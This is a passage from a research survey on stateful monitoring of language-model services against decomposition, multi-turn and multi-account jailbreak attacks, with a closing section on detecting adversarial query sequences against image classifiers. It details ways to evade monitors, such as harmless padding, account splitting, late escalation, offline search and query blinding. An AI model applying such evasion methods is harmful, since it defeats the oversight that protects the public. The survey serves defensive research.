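# Stateful monitoring against attackers who plan entire conversations

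## What can a monitor with memory see that a filter without memory cannot?

Companies that offer language models over the internet usually run a second system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks what the company forbids, such as help with a cyberattack. Most of these systems judge one request at a time. A stateful monitor judges each request together with earlier ones, so a series of requests can count as evidence of misuse even when no single request would. Network administrators used this approach against intruders, and mail providers used it against spammers, well before language models were widely used. It is still disputed whether memory helps once an attacker knows about it and plans a whole conversation, or a whole set of accounts, around it.

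A *stateless filter* judges each request using only that request, or the request and its answer. A filter that refuses every message asking for malware is stateless. A *stateful monitor* also uses earlier requests, answers or decisions. For example, it might answer an account's first question about a company's login page but block the twentieth. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) drew this contrast for image classifiers. Earlier defenses had examined each image by itself, while the paper's defense kept a history of each account's images and looked for runs of nearly identical ones.

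Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give an example of why anyone would want the memory. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models at each step of recruitment, from the cover letter to the interview answers. Honest applicants ask for the same help every day, and a request for a cover letter does not reveal that the name on it is false. A monitor that holds all the requests of one account could at least pick out twenty cover letters in twenty names. (A career adviser's account would look much the same.)

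The job fraud is a *decomposition attack*, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. If the requests come from several sessions or accounts, it is also a *distributed attack*. A *multi-turn attack* spreads over several turns of one conversation, for instance by moving in small steps from a general question to a forbidden one. *Sybil accounts* are many accounts run by one actor posing as different people. Most of these attacks are *black-box*, meaning the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the defense works and changes the attack to suit. For example, an attacker who learns that a monitor rereads the last fifty messages might send fifty harmless ones between any two that matter.

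### The parts of a stateful monitor

Any stateful monitor has to store information, decide which requests belong together, add up the evidence and act when the total is high. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results.

In this system, an ordinary monitor first gives each incoming request, with its context, a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second model turns the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system compares the embedding with the centres of clusters of earlier requests from all accounts, then adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps a buffer of suspicious entries, sorted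 by score and without duplicates. If the highest few scores in a buffer add up to more than a threshold, the system passes those entries to another language model, which reads them together and allows or refuses the current request. A high score on the current request can also trigger this review. The added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Other designs store different information. Chen and colleagues stored compact encodings of images for a limited time, partly to save space and partly because storing users' queries for long is a privacy risk. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept the prompts with the highest harm scores, up to 30 per user.

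The set of requests that a monitor judges together is its *unit of memory*: a conversation, an account, or all traffic. *SafeDream*, a detector discussed below, adds up evidence within one conversation. The buffer of 30 prompts belongs to an account. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor that covers all traffic and doesn't need to know which account sent each request. A monitor cannot use evidence outside its unit. An attacker can therefore empty a per-conversation memory by opening a new conversation, and a per-account memory by opening a new account. Neither method empties a memory of all traffic, but a monitor with such a memory has to find a few related requests among everyone's. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that an attack can pass if the monitor splits it over several histories, and that unrelated honest users can look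 like one attacker if the monitor merges their requests.

Responses to a flag range from refusing one request to closing the account. Chen and colleagues close the account, and they measure their defense by the number of accounts an attacker uses up before succeeding. They assume that each new account requires the attacker to obtain something, such as a valid credit card or phone number. They also suggest delaying the ban by a random number of queries, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it.

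When a monitor checks a conversation is a separate choice from how much of it the monitor reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by the part of the record it reads, the messages at which it checks, and the way it scores them. A monitor that checks only finished conversations can correctly identify an attack but too late to stop it, for example after data has been stolen and can't be recovered.

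### How to count its mistakes

Four measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | the share of attacks that the monitor flags | it flags 8 of 10 attacks: 80% |
| False positive rate | the share of legitimate requests, conversations or users that it flags | it flags 1 honest user in 1,000: 0.1% |
| AUC | the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random legitimate case | a coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect ranking 1 |
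| Attack success rate | the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal | 3 of 20 attempts succeed: 15% |

Recall and attack success rate do not have to add up to 100%. A monitor may flag an attack after the attacker has got what he wanted, and an attack that is never flagged may still fail because the model's answers weren't good enough.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a stateless safety classifier, on two kinds of attack prompt. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, and 0.60 on the pieces of decomposition attacks, which is not far above guessing.

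A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is counted per query, per conversation or per user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and they count false positives per benign conversation. Chen and colleagues count false positives per query. They set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and note that a lower rate may be needed in practice. At 0.1%, an honest customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would trigger one flag on average, and in their scheme a flag can lead to the customer losing their account. Similarly, if a text monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and its errors are independent, about 9.5% of users who send 100 requests will get at least one false flag.

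Even a false positive rate per user can mislead when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per user. The monitor flags about 1,000 innocent people, so even if it catches all ten attackers, only about 1% of the people it flags are guilty.

Security researchers have long known this problem as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer installation where 2 in every 100,000 log records belonged to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were real. Raising that share to 66% required a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduced the share to 58%, so the share depended far more on the false alarm rate than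 on recall.

High AUC figures therefore deserve some suspicion. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company could use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing it only up to a tolerable false positive rate, and reporting recall together with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Pramod and colleagues instead report recall at a fixed false positive rate, since precision changes with the proportion of attacks in the test set. Their cap of 10% of benign conversations is fine for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but on a million conversations it would permit up to 100,000 false flags.

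### Adding up weak evidence

Memory can help with this problem. Suppose again that ten of a million users are attackers, and that an attacker is three times as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request. The request then has a *likelihood ratio* of three. A stateless filter that sees one such request can raise its estimate of the chance that the sender is an attacker from 0.001% to 0.003%, which is too low to justify blocking the user.

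A stateful monitor can multiply. If the requests are independent, the rule is:

odds after n requests = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is the likelihood ratio of one request. Six requests with a ratio of 3 give 3⁶ = 729, and ten give 59,049. The chance that the user is an attacker rises to about 0.7% after six requests and 37% after ten.

Counting users gives the same result. Suppose that ten of a million users are attackers, who always send this kind of request, and that ordinary users send it one time in three. After six requests each, all ten attackers and about 1,372 ordinary users will have sent nothing else, the ordinary users by chance. After ten requests, only about 17 ordinary users remain alongside the ten attackers. The others drop out because few ordinary users keep sending only this kind of request, even though no single request has become more suspicious.

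Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied this arithmetic to port scanners, machines that try one network address after another in search of a vulnerable server. Scanners guess, so most of their connection attempts fail. The researchers assumed that an attempt succeeds 80% of the time for a legitimate visitor and 20% of the time for a scanner, which gives a failure a likelihood ratio of 4 and a success 1/4. The detector multiplied the ratios for each source address and flagged the source once the product reached 99, the threshold for a target of 99% recall and 1% false positives. Three failures in a row give 64 and four give 256, so four were enough. On traffic from two research laboratories, the method generally flagged scanners after four or five attempts.

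Jung and colleagues also acknowledge the method's limits. The multiplication assumes that attempts are independent, so a scanner that alternates between a dead address and a live one multiplies the running product by 4, then by 1/4, and never reaches the threshold. They also treated each source address as one actor and left scans from many addresses out of scope.

Independence is a strong assumption for conversations too. A programmer with a broken login page may ask ten related questions in an afternoon, and those are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The defender gets the 37% in the example when the assumption holds.

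Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a relative of this method for multi-turn attacks. Their detector turns each turn's risk score into log-odds, written Λ, so that multiplying becomes adding. It subtracts κ, the average value in benign conversations, and keeps a running total G that cannot fall below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a set level. G cannot fall below zero, so an attacker can't open with fifty innocent turns to offset later attack turns. But the attacker can still mix innocent turns in between. If an attack turn adds 2 to G and an innocent turn subtracts 1, following each attack turn with two innocent ones keeps G at 2 or below indefinitely.

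### What padding does to an average

Padding, the harmless requests an attacker adds to lower suspicion, does the most harm to monitors that average their scores. Averages are weak even without padding. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that the weighted average of equal scores is that same score, however many there are. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, just as one turn does, so they never reach a threshold of 0.7.

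If a monitor averages harm scores, an attacker can lower the average by adding harmless requests. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9 each and the monitor flags an account when its average passes 0.5. Four harmless requests at 0.1 each bring the average down to 0.44, so the monitor no longer flags the account. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured this effect within single prompts, using a detector that averaged a harm score over the text. Attack success was 2.5% with two harmless sentences added, 19% with four, 67% with six and 90% with eight.

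Adding scores instead of averaging them prevents the dilution, but a plain sum puts heavy users at a disadvantage. An honest user with 100 requests at 0.1 reaches a total of 10, while the attacker with three requests at 0.9 reaches only 2.7. Designers therefore tend to give most weight to the highest scores. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a score weighted this way stayed at 57, against a threshold of 6, through 256 added sentences. After recalibration, even the plain average stayed above its threshold through all 256 sentences, because it settled at the filler's average score, which was still above the new threshold. Filler written to score as strongly harmless might push the average lower.

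Corll's own formula adds the highest score in the conversation to a bonus for the share of turns that look suspicious. Four turns that each score 0.5 now come to 0.95 and trigger a block. However, harmless turns shrink the bonus because they lower that share. Of the 54 attacks that the formula missed, 15 were conversations with harmless opening turns.

Padding with harmless queries can distort a monitor's calculations, and enough of it can also push a user's early queries out of memory if the monitor rereads only the most recent ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that their buffer, which keeps the most suspicious prompts, resisted this better, although heavy padding still increased false positives for every classifier they tried.

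A language model that reads the whole history can also miss harmful content. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), the number of harmful sentences stayed fixed, and models found a smaller share of them as harmless sentences were added. In *Magnet* (2026), however, adding benign sessions had little effect on the performance of detectors that work across sessions. Careful design seems able to reduce the effect of padding with harmless content, at least where the harmful requests still score higher than the rest.

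### When ordinary users send the same requests

If the attacker sends only requests that ordinary users send equally often, each likelihood ratio is 1, and so is their product. However many requests the user sends, the chance that this user is an attacker stays at 0.001%. A larger buffer or a more capable language model would not help, because the requests provide no evidence to accumulate.

A ratio close to 1 is nearly as good for the attacker as a ratio of exactly 1. At a ratio of 3, the user is more likely than not to be an attacker after 11 requests, but at a ratio of 1.1 this takes 121 requests, and the attacker may have finished the job by then.

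This case decides whether stateful monitoring works against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker controls half of the ratio between how common a request is among attackers and how common it is among ordinary users. Attackers who know about the monitor can lower the ratio by dropping requests that stand out, so a ratio of 3 measured on attackers who had never heard of it may not hold for them. Whether the monitor can still catch them depends on whether they can finish the harmful task without any request, or combination of requests, that ordinary users seldom send.

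Memory gives a monitor a real advantage in detecting combinations of requests. Suppose one ordinary user in 100 asks for help with A, one in 100 asks for help with B, and only one in 10,000 asks for both. Suppose also that one attacker in 100 is working on a task that needs both A and B, and that the other attackers ask for neither. Then A and B each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a stateless filter, however good, can't use either request to distinguish attackers from ordinary users. But the pair is 100 times as common among attackers as among ordinary users, and a monitor with both requests in its unit of memory can use that difference.

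The attacker can respond by sending A from one account and B from another, so that each account shows a single request with a ratio of 1. A monitor that covers all traffic receives both requests, but it also receives about 10,000 requests each for A and B from everyone else, so it needs more information to match the attacker's two.

Testing a monitor on this case requires *matched controls*, which are legitimate requests for the same help that an attack needs, like the honest applicant's cover letter. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 of them for 91 harmful programming tasks and compared how often a monitor blocks them with how often it blocks the attacker's requests. If the two rates are equal, the monitor has learned to recognise only the subject, not who is asking. Many evaluations use only unrelated chat as their legitimate traffic, so a monitor can do well on them by recognising the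 subject alone.

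## How do attackers plan a conversation, and how well does it work against filters without memory?

An attacker who wants to pass for an ordinary user has to keep the harmful purpose out of each request. The attacker can instead steer a conversation toward that purpose, seek several answers that together serve it, or combine answers only after the conversations are over.

### Where the purpose hides

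In *gradual escalation*, the attacker moves in small steps from a harmless question to a forbidden one. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes how Crescendo, a 2024 method that many later studies use for comparison, cites the model's earlier replies to justify each further step. By the end, the attacker may only need to ask the model to continue from its last answer, which leaves a filter that reads only this request with almost nothing to judge.

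*Decomposition within one conversation* requires no forbidden request. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of the attacker who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, all of which a hobby shooter could also ask.

The attacker can also send the pieces from separate sessions or accounts, which makes the attack distributed. Brown and colleagues note that AI companies' misuse reports, including Anthropic's on a 2025 espionage campaign, describe attackers who split their work into harmless-looking tasks.

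An escalation attack ends with a harmful answer, so a stateless filter that reads answers as well as requests still has one chance to block it. A decomposition attack may not give the filter that chance, because every answer may be as harmless as the question.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn attack methods in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") and asked how much history a defender would need to recognise each. They sorted the methods into four overlapping classes. *Dialogue escalation* includes decomposition within one conversation, and *session splitting* covers the distributed attacks. The other two, *strategy refinement* and *trajectory branching*, are named for how the attacker chooses what to send.

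| Plan | Where the purpose shows | History a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | in the direction of the requests | the whole conversation |
| Decomposition within one conversation | in the answers taken together | the whole conversation |
| Pieces spread over sessions or accounts | only after the attacker combines them | all the sessions, linked to each other |

The last row is based on argument alone, because Li and colleagues tested only attacks that run in a single conversation. They found no implementations of split or branching attacks that suited controlled experiments.

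Those tests examined whether escalation works only because long conversations wear down a model's refusals. They compared three ways of pursuing the same harmful requests: asking directly, asking again with slight rewording after each refusal, and escalating from safe topics over a similar number of turns. The attack success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% against GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% against Llama 3.3 70B, so persistence alone helped very little.

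In a second test, the lead-up questions had graded levels of malice, and the researchers varied only their order. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time when the level rose, 48% when the levels were shuffled, and 46% when low-level questions were repeated. On two older Vicuna models, however, repeating low-level questions worked exactly as well as escalating, so order seems to matter mainly when the target model is harder to attack.

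This slightly helps a monitor that reads whole conversations, because it can look for the same rise that makes the attack work. But the attacker can choose the shape of the rise, and a late jump leaves the monitor little time to act. Even steps did best on average, but on Llama 3 a schedule that stayed low and then jumped at the end reached 96%, compared with 68% for even steps.

Some turns in a successful attack are unnecessary. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from attack conversations and had the target model answer the final request again. In the successful attacks, removing the exchange made the final answer safe in 47.1% of cases. The other 52.9% of exchanges were redundant, at least when removed one at a time. An attacker who knew which exchanges were redundant could presumably leave out many of them, giving a monitor less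 evidence to combine.

He and colleagues also compared when successful and failed conversations became harmful. Successful conversations typically opened with requests that a safety classifier rated safe and grew more harmful later. Failed ones either became too harmful too early or stayed harmless to the end.

### From a fixed script to a planner

The simplest attacker writes the whole conversation in advance and sends it regardless of the replies. This takes little effort, but the attacker cannot recover from a refusal and keeps sending messages after the model has complied.

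An attacker can use each reply to choose the next turn. Li and colleagues ran the X-Teaming attack system in three configurations with the same limits on turns and retries. The first followed a fixed plan, the second adjusted its plan from feedback, and the third used language models to diagnose failures and rewrite the plan. The success rate rose from 54% to 64% to 82% against GPT-4o, and from 27% to 34% to 47% against Gemini 3.1 Flash. The more adaptive configurations also had more planning resources, so reading replies does not account for all of the gain.

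Attackers can also search by trying several possible next turns, seeing how the model answers each, and continuing the most promising branches. Li and colleagues point out that a defender then has to link the branches to each other, since each may look ordinary and only the pattern of attempts reveals the search.

Searching against a monitored service therefore has a drawback, and some attackers avoid it by searching elsewhere. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) used branching only to train an attacker model. At each turn, the attacker wrote four candidate requests and the target answered each, splitting the conversation into four. The system discarded branches that went off topic or broke the required format, kept a limited number of the rest, and continued for up to five turns. A safety classifier then marked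 each surviving path as a success or a failure, and reinforcement learning made the attacker more likely to repeat the choices on successful paths. Because many paths shared an opening, the training could compare different continuations from the same point.

Guo and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The trained attacker succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 26% for the best of eight other methods. They switched off the branching in these final tests, partly because providers can block clients who repeatedly trigger safety violations.

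Much of the evidence that a per-account memory could collect consists of failed attempts. If an attacker makes those attempts on his own model and sends the service only the refined conversation, a stateful monitor has no record of the failures.

Training on whole dialogues requires deciding which turns deserve credit for a success. He and colleagues used their removal test for this, giving a turn more credit the more its removal reduced the harmfulness of the final answer. In failed conversations, their method put most of the blame on turns that strayed from the topic or were too harmful or too harmless for their place in the dialogue. It also penalised any turn that drew a refusal.

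In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that also learns when to stop. Before each turn, it ends the conversation if it judges that the last reply already satisfies the harmful request. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, it succeeded 76.0% of the time in an average of 3.0 turns, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed plan, which always took seven turns. In tests against six models, the median successful attack took two turns.

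Two turns give a per-conversation monitor very little evidence. In the previous section's example, it took 11 requests, even at a likelihood ratio of 3 per request, before the user was more likely than not to be an attacker. Failed attempts were longer, averaging 7.6 turns on one set of requests, so the conversations with the most evidence tend to be the ones in which the attack failed.

### Success rates on current models

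Some of the earlier evidence comes from human testers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues reported that people using multi-turn conversations succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated single-prompt attacks beat less than 10% of the time. Their dataset, MHJ, contains 537 of these conversations. Attacks from a newer collection, *MultiBreak* (2026), had a success rate against GPT-4.1-mini over 30 percentage points higher than MHJ's.

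Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not rank published multi-turn results because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Comparisons within one study are safer. The table gives some from 2026, all on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The middle column shows the best training-free attack from Feng and colleagues and the best single-prompt attack from Qiao and colleagues.

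| Target model | Simpler attack | Trained or evolved multi-turn attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3% | 38.4% | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 53.5% | Feng and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 66.0% | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 59.7% | Qiao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1% | 35.8% | Qiao and colleagues |

Ready-made attacks mostly fail against recent models, while attacks fitted to a particular target often succeed. Feng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each model in their rows. Qiao and colleagues kept an archive of conversation plans, each a sequence of phases with a goal and a number of turns. A language model repeatedly altered and recombined the plans that had worked best, using transcripts that showed where earlier attempts went wrong. Success also differed greatly by type of request, which the averages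 don't show. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plans succeeded on 91% of the cybercrime requests and none of the chemical and biological ones.

An attacker that reads the target's replies can do worse than one that writes its whole plan in advance. When Feng and colleagues trained two rival methods against GPT-6 Astra, the one that planned in advance had a success rate of 26.4%, compared with 3.8% for He and colleagues' method, which read the replies.

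An attacker needs many conversations with a target to fit an attack to it, and the provider can record those conversations, as well as any retries. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes an attacker that trained only on a small Llama model and then replayed its conversations unchanged against Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded on 13.2% of HarmBench requests with one try and 52.8% with ten. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded on 45.3% and 89.9%. A stateless filter treats the tenth try the same as the first. A monitor that keeps a history for each account could count the previous nine tries if the attacker made them all from one account.

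The strongest models in these studies resist better when the attacker has no conversation to build on. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A tree search that rewrote prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded on 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% of them. Fixed disguises such as ciphers, which Franco tried on the first two models, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Franco counted a success only if four of five judge models agreed, a stricter rule than most, which partly explains the low figures.

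Some attacks called "multi-turn" often succeed on the first turn. In *PsychJail* (2026), the median success for an attacker trained to use psychological persuasion came on the first turn against all four targets. In *ADVERSA* (2026), attacks succeeded in four of 15 conversations with three current models, and three of those successes came in the first round. That sample is tiny, but whenever the first request works, memory of the conversation doesn't help, and a better stateless filter might be enough.

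A more basic problem with using any of these rates to judge filters is that they mostly measure the target model's own willingness to refuse, and the target model reads the entire conversation. The rates show that a model can have the full history and still comply, so access to the history does not by itself stop an escalation. They don't show how well a stateless filter performs, which has to be tested directly. Franco says explicitly that the study leaves out the filters and monitoring that companies run around a model.

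### What the harmless pieces are worth

In a decomposition attack, unlike in escalation, the attacker gets only fragments and has to assemble them, which doesn't help if the assembly takes as much skill as the original task. Brown and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure whether a capable model that refuses harmful requests still helps an attacker who otherwise has only a weak model that refuses nothing. They call the gain over the weak model alone *misuse uplift*.

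Most existing test questions were unsuitable because weak models could answer them or capable models did not refuse them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics to be more harmful, which produced 4,800 questions. They kept the 4,042 for which several capable models that were willing to answer gave the same answer. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused. They then removed any that weak models did not get wrong in at least four of five runs, which left fifty questions on biology and some on cybersecurity.

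In the attack, a weak model splits the question into smaller ones, the capable model answers each separately, and the weak model works out the final answer from the replies. Every attack could call the capable model up to twelve times per question. Brown and colleagues also built a stronger version by training the weak model to split questions better. They used 700 training examples from harmless questions only, so a well-guarded commercial model could supply the examples without refusing.

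The table shows the share of the biology questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column uses the best of four methods for each model, which makes the jailbreaks look slightly more effective than they are.

| Model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Stronger decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
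| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5's jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained. The questions are multiple choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5 scored far below chance when asked directly because it refused nearly every question. Guessing among four options would yield about 25%, and Brown and colleagues say that the weak model alone scored close to that. Compared with guessing, GPT-5 contributed about 25 percentage points rather than 49, which is still a large gain.

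Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition outperforms the best jailbreaks, and their figures support this for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o. The methods were about level on the two Claude models, and jailbreaks did better on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This pattern would make sense if decomposition is mainly a way around refusals. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker a complete answer with nothing to assemble, so decomposition is most useful when jailbreaks fail, as they mostly did on GPT-5. If newer models keep getting harder to jailbreak, more attackers will have a reason to split their tasks.

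GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. It is unusual for an account to have about half its questions refused, so a monitor with memory could notice it. An adaptive attacker would presumably respond by splitting the task differently until the refusals stopped.

### What a per-request classifier makes of the pieces

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could recognise the pieces one at a time. The legitimate cases were pieces of the original hazardous-topic questions, which capable models almost always answer, and the attacks were pieces of the refused questions. The comparison is demanding because both sets cover the same subjects, so a classifier can't succeed just by detecting biology.

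As the previous section noted, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the prompts, all from the same attack generator used in the test, which raised the AUC to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for jailbreaks. Training closed much of the gap to a perfect score for jailbreaks but less of it for decomposition. No real defender can count on having training data from the attacker's generator, since the attacker could switch to a different model for splitting the task.

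Successful escalations can be just as hard to recognise turn by turn. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that measures how strongly a request pushes the model's parameters in a direction typical of harmful prompts. They compared 149 successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B against real conversations from ordinary users. Scoring one user turn at a time, the detector had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Crescendo had not been adapted to this detector. Its requests resembled ordinary ones because that is how the attack gets a model to comply. The detector read only the users' turns, however, so the result does not show how well filters that also check the answers would do.

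Attackers who split a task can make the pieces even harder to classify by making them smaller. Brown and colleagues found that when a question was split into more pieces, each piece looked more like a harmless request and the final answers were more accurate. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the capable model would answer directly, so it helps the attacker only when the model would otherwise refuse. Finer splitting also takes more requests, which is no disadvantage against a stateless filter but leaves a longer trail for a monitor that keeps a history, such as the per-user buffer that Brown and colleagues tested in the same paper.

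## How did stateful defenses for image classifiers work?

Attacks on image classifiers can leave a much longer record of queries than attacks on language models. An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "dog" or "truck", and an attacker who wants it to mislabel a particular picture may first have to send tens of thousands of nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues designed their 2019 detector to look for these near-copies. Two later defenses, Blacklight and PIHA, also look for them, but they store images differently and respond differently to a match.

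### Why attackers send near-copies

An *adversarial example* is an ordinary input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it. For an original image x, an altered image x′ and a classifier f, this means:

distance(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The limit ε is small enough that a person would give the original and altered pictures the same label. Chen and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most of their tests, the attacker also had to get the classifier to give a particular wrong label, such as "truck" for a picture of a dog.

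An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score for "truck" and change the pixels accordingly. A black-box attacker has to infer this from the model's answers. If the service returns only a label, one answer reveals very little, because a slightly altered image of a dog is nearly always still labeled "dog". The attacker learns more from images close to the *decision boundary*, where a tiny change switches the label.

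Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that search there. Both start from a picture of a truck and move it gradually toward the dog while keeping the classifier's label as "truck". The first, NES (natural evolution strategies), estimates the best direction to move in. At each step, it makes four slightly altered versions of the current image, submits 50 random near-copies of each, and scores each version by the share of its copies labeled "truck", so one step takes 200 queries. The second, the Boundary attack, instead alternates small moves toward the dog with small random sideways moves that keep the "truck" label.

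Neither attack can easily spread its queries out. When the researchers made the Boundary attack's steps large enough to escape detection, it stopped finding adversarial examples. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested eight such attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

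### One history for each account

Chen and colleagues' detector runs alongside the classifier. It converts each new image q into an encoding E(q), a list of 256 numbers, and finds the 50 closest encodings, e₁ to e₅₀, in the same account's history. It then takes the mean distance:

D(q) = (‖E(q) − e₁‖ + … + ‖E(q) − e₅₀‖) / 50

If D(q) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query and clears the account's history, and the service can close the account. To set the threshold, the researchers treated the classifier's whole training set, in random order, as queries from honest users and chose the value that would flag 0.1% of them.

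Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces attackers to spread their images further apart, but the gain levels off at around 50. The detector also can't flag an account until it has 50 earlier images to compare with, so an attacker can make 50 queries from each new account without being flagged.

The detector compares encodings because raw pixels are too easy to manipulate. Shifting a picture slightly sideways can change most of its pixel values, although it looks the same to a person. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network, the *encoder*, to give similar-looking images similar encodings. They took a network that already classified the images, replaced its last layer with one that outputs the 256 numbers, and trained it further on pairs of images. Some pairs joined an image with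 a rotated, cropped, brightened or otherwise altered copy of itself, and the rest joined two different images. The training minimised this quantity:

L = ‖a − a′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖b − c‖²)

Here a and a′ are the encodings of an image and its altered copy, b and c are the encodings of two different images, and m is √10. The first term pulls a and a′ together. The second pushes b and c apart, and is zero once the distance between them is at least m.

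Using only the nearest neighbours also protects the detector from simple padding with dummy images. An earlier detector, PRADA, checked whether the distances between an account's images followed a bell curve, and Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could restore the curve by inserting dummy images. These don't move the near-copies further apart, so they help the attacker evade a nearest-neighbour detector only if there are enough of them to push the near-copies out of the history.

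### Counting the cost in accounts

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. Both attacks succeeded every time. The Boundary attack needed about 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while NES needed about 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 images in an account's history before it can flag the next one.

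The monitor prevented none of these attacks, but each detection closes an account. An attacker would have to open nearly 300 accounts to get one mislabelled picture with the Boundary attack, and thousands with NES.

Chen and colleagues then asked how far an attacker who knew about the detector could reduce this number. Their method, *query blinding*, lets an attacker learn an image's label without sending that image. A *blinding function* turns the image into a different-looking one, and a *revealing function* works out the original's label from the classifier's answer. For example, an attacker could brighten an image of a truck. The classifier usually gives the brightened truck the same label as the original, so the attacker can use the answer unchanged. But a blinding function strong enough to hide the resemblance may also change the label.

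The researchers tried eight simple transformations and an *auto-encoder*. The auto-encoder is a neural network that they trained to redraw an image differently each time without changing its label. For the blinded NES attacks, they also reduced the number of near-copies per score from 50 to two. The table shows results for the auto-encoder and for brightening, which was the best of the simple transformations. The averages include only successful attempts.

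| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| NES with brightening | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
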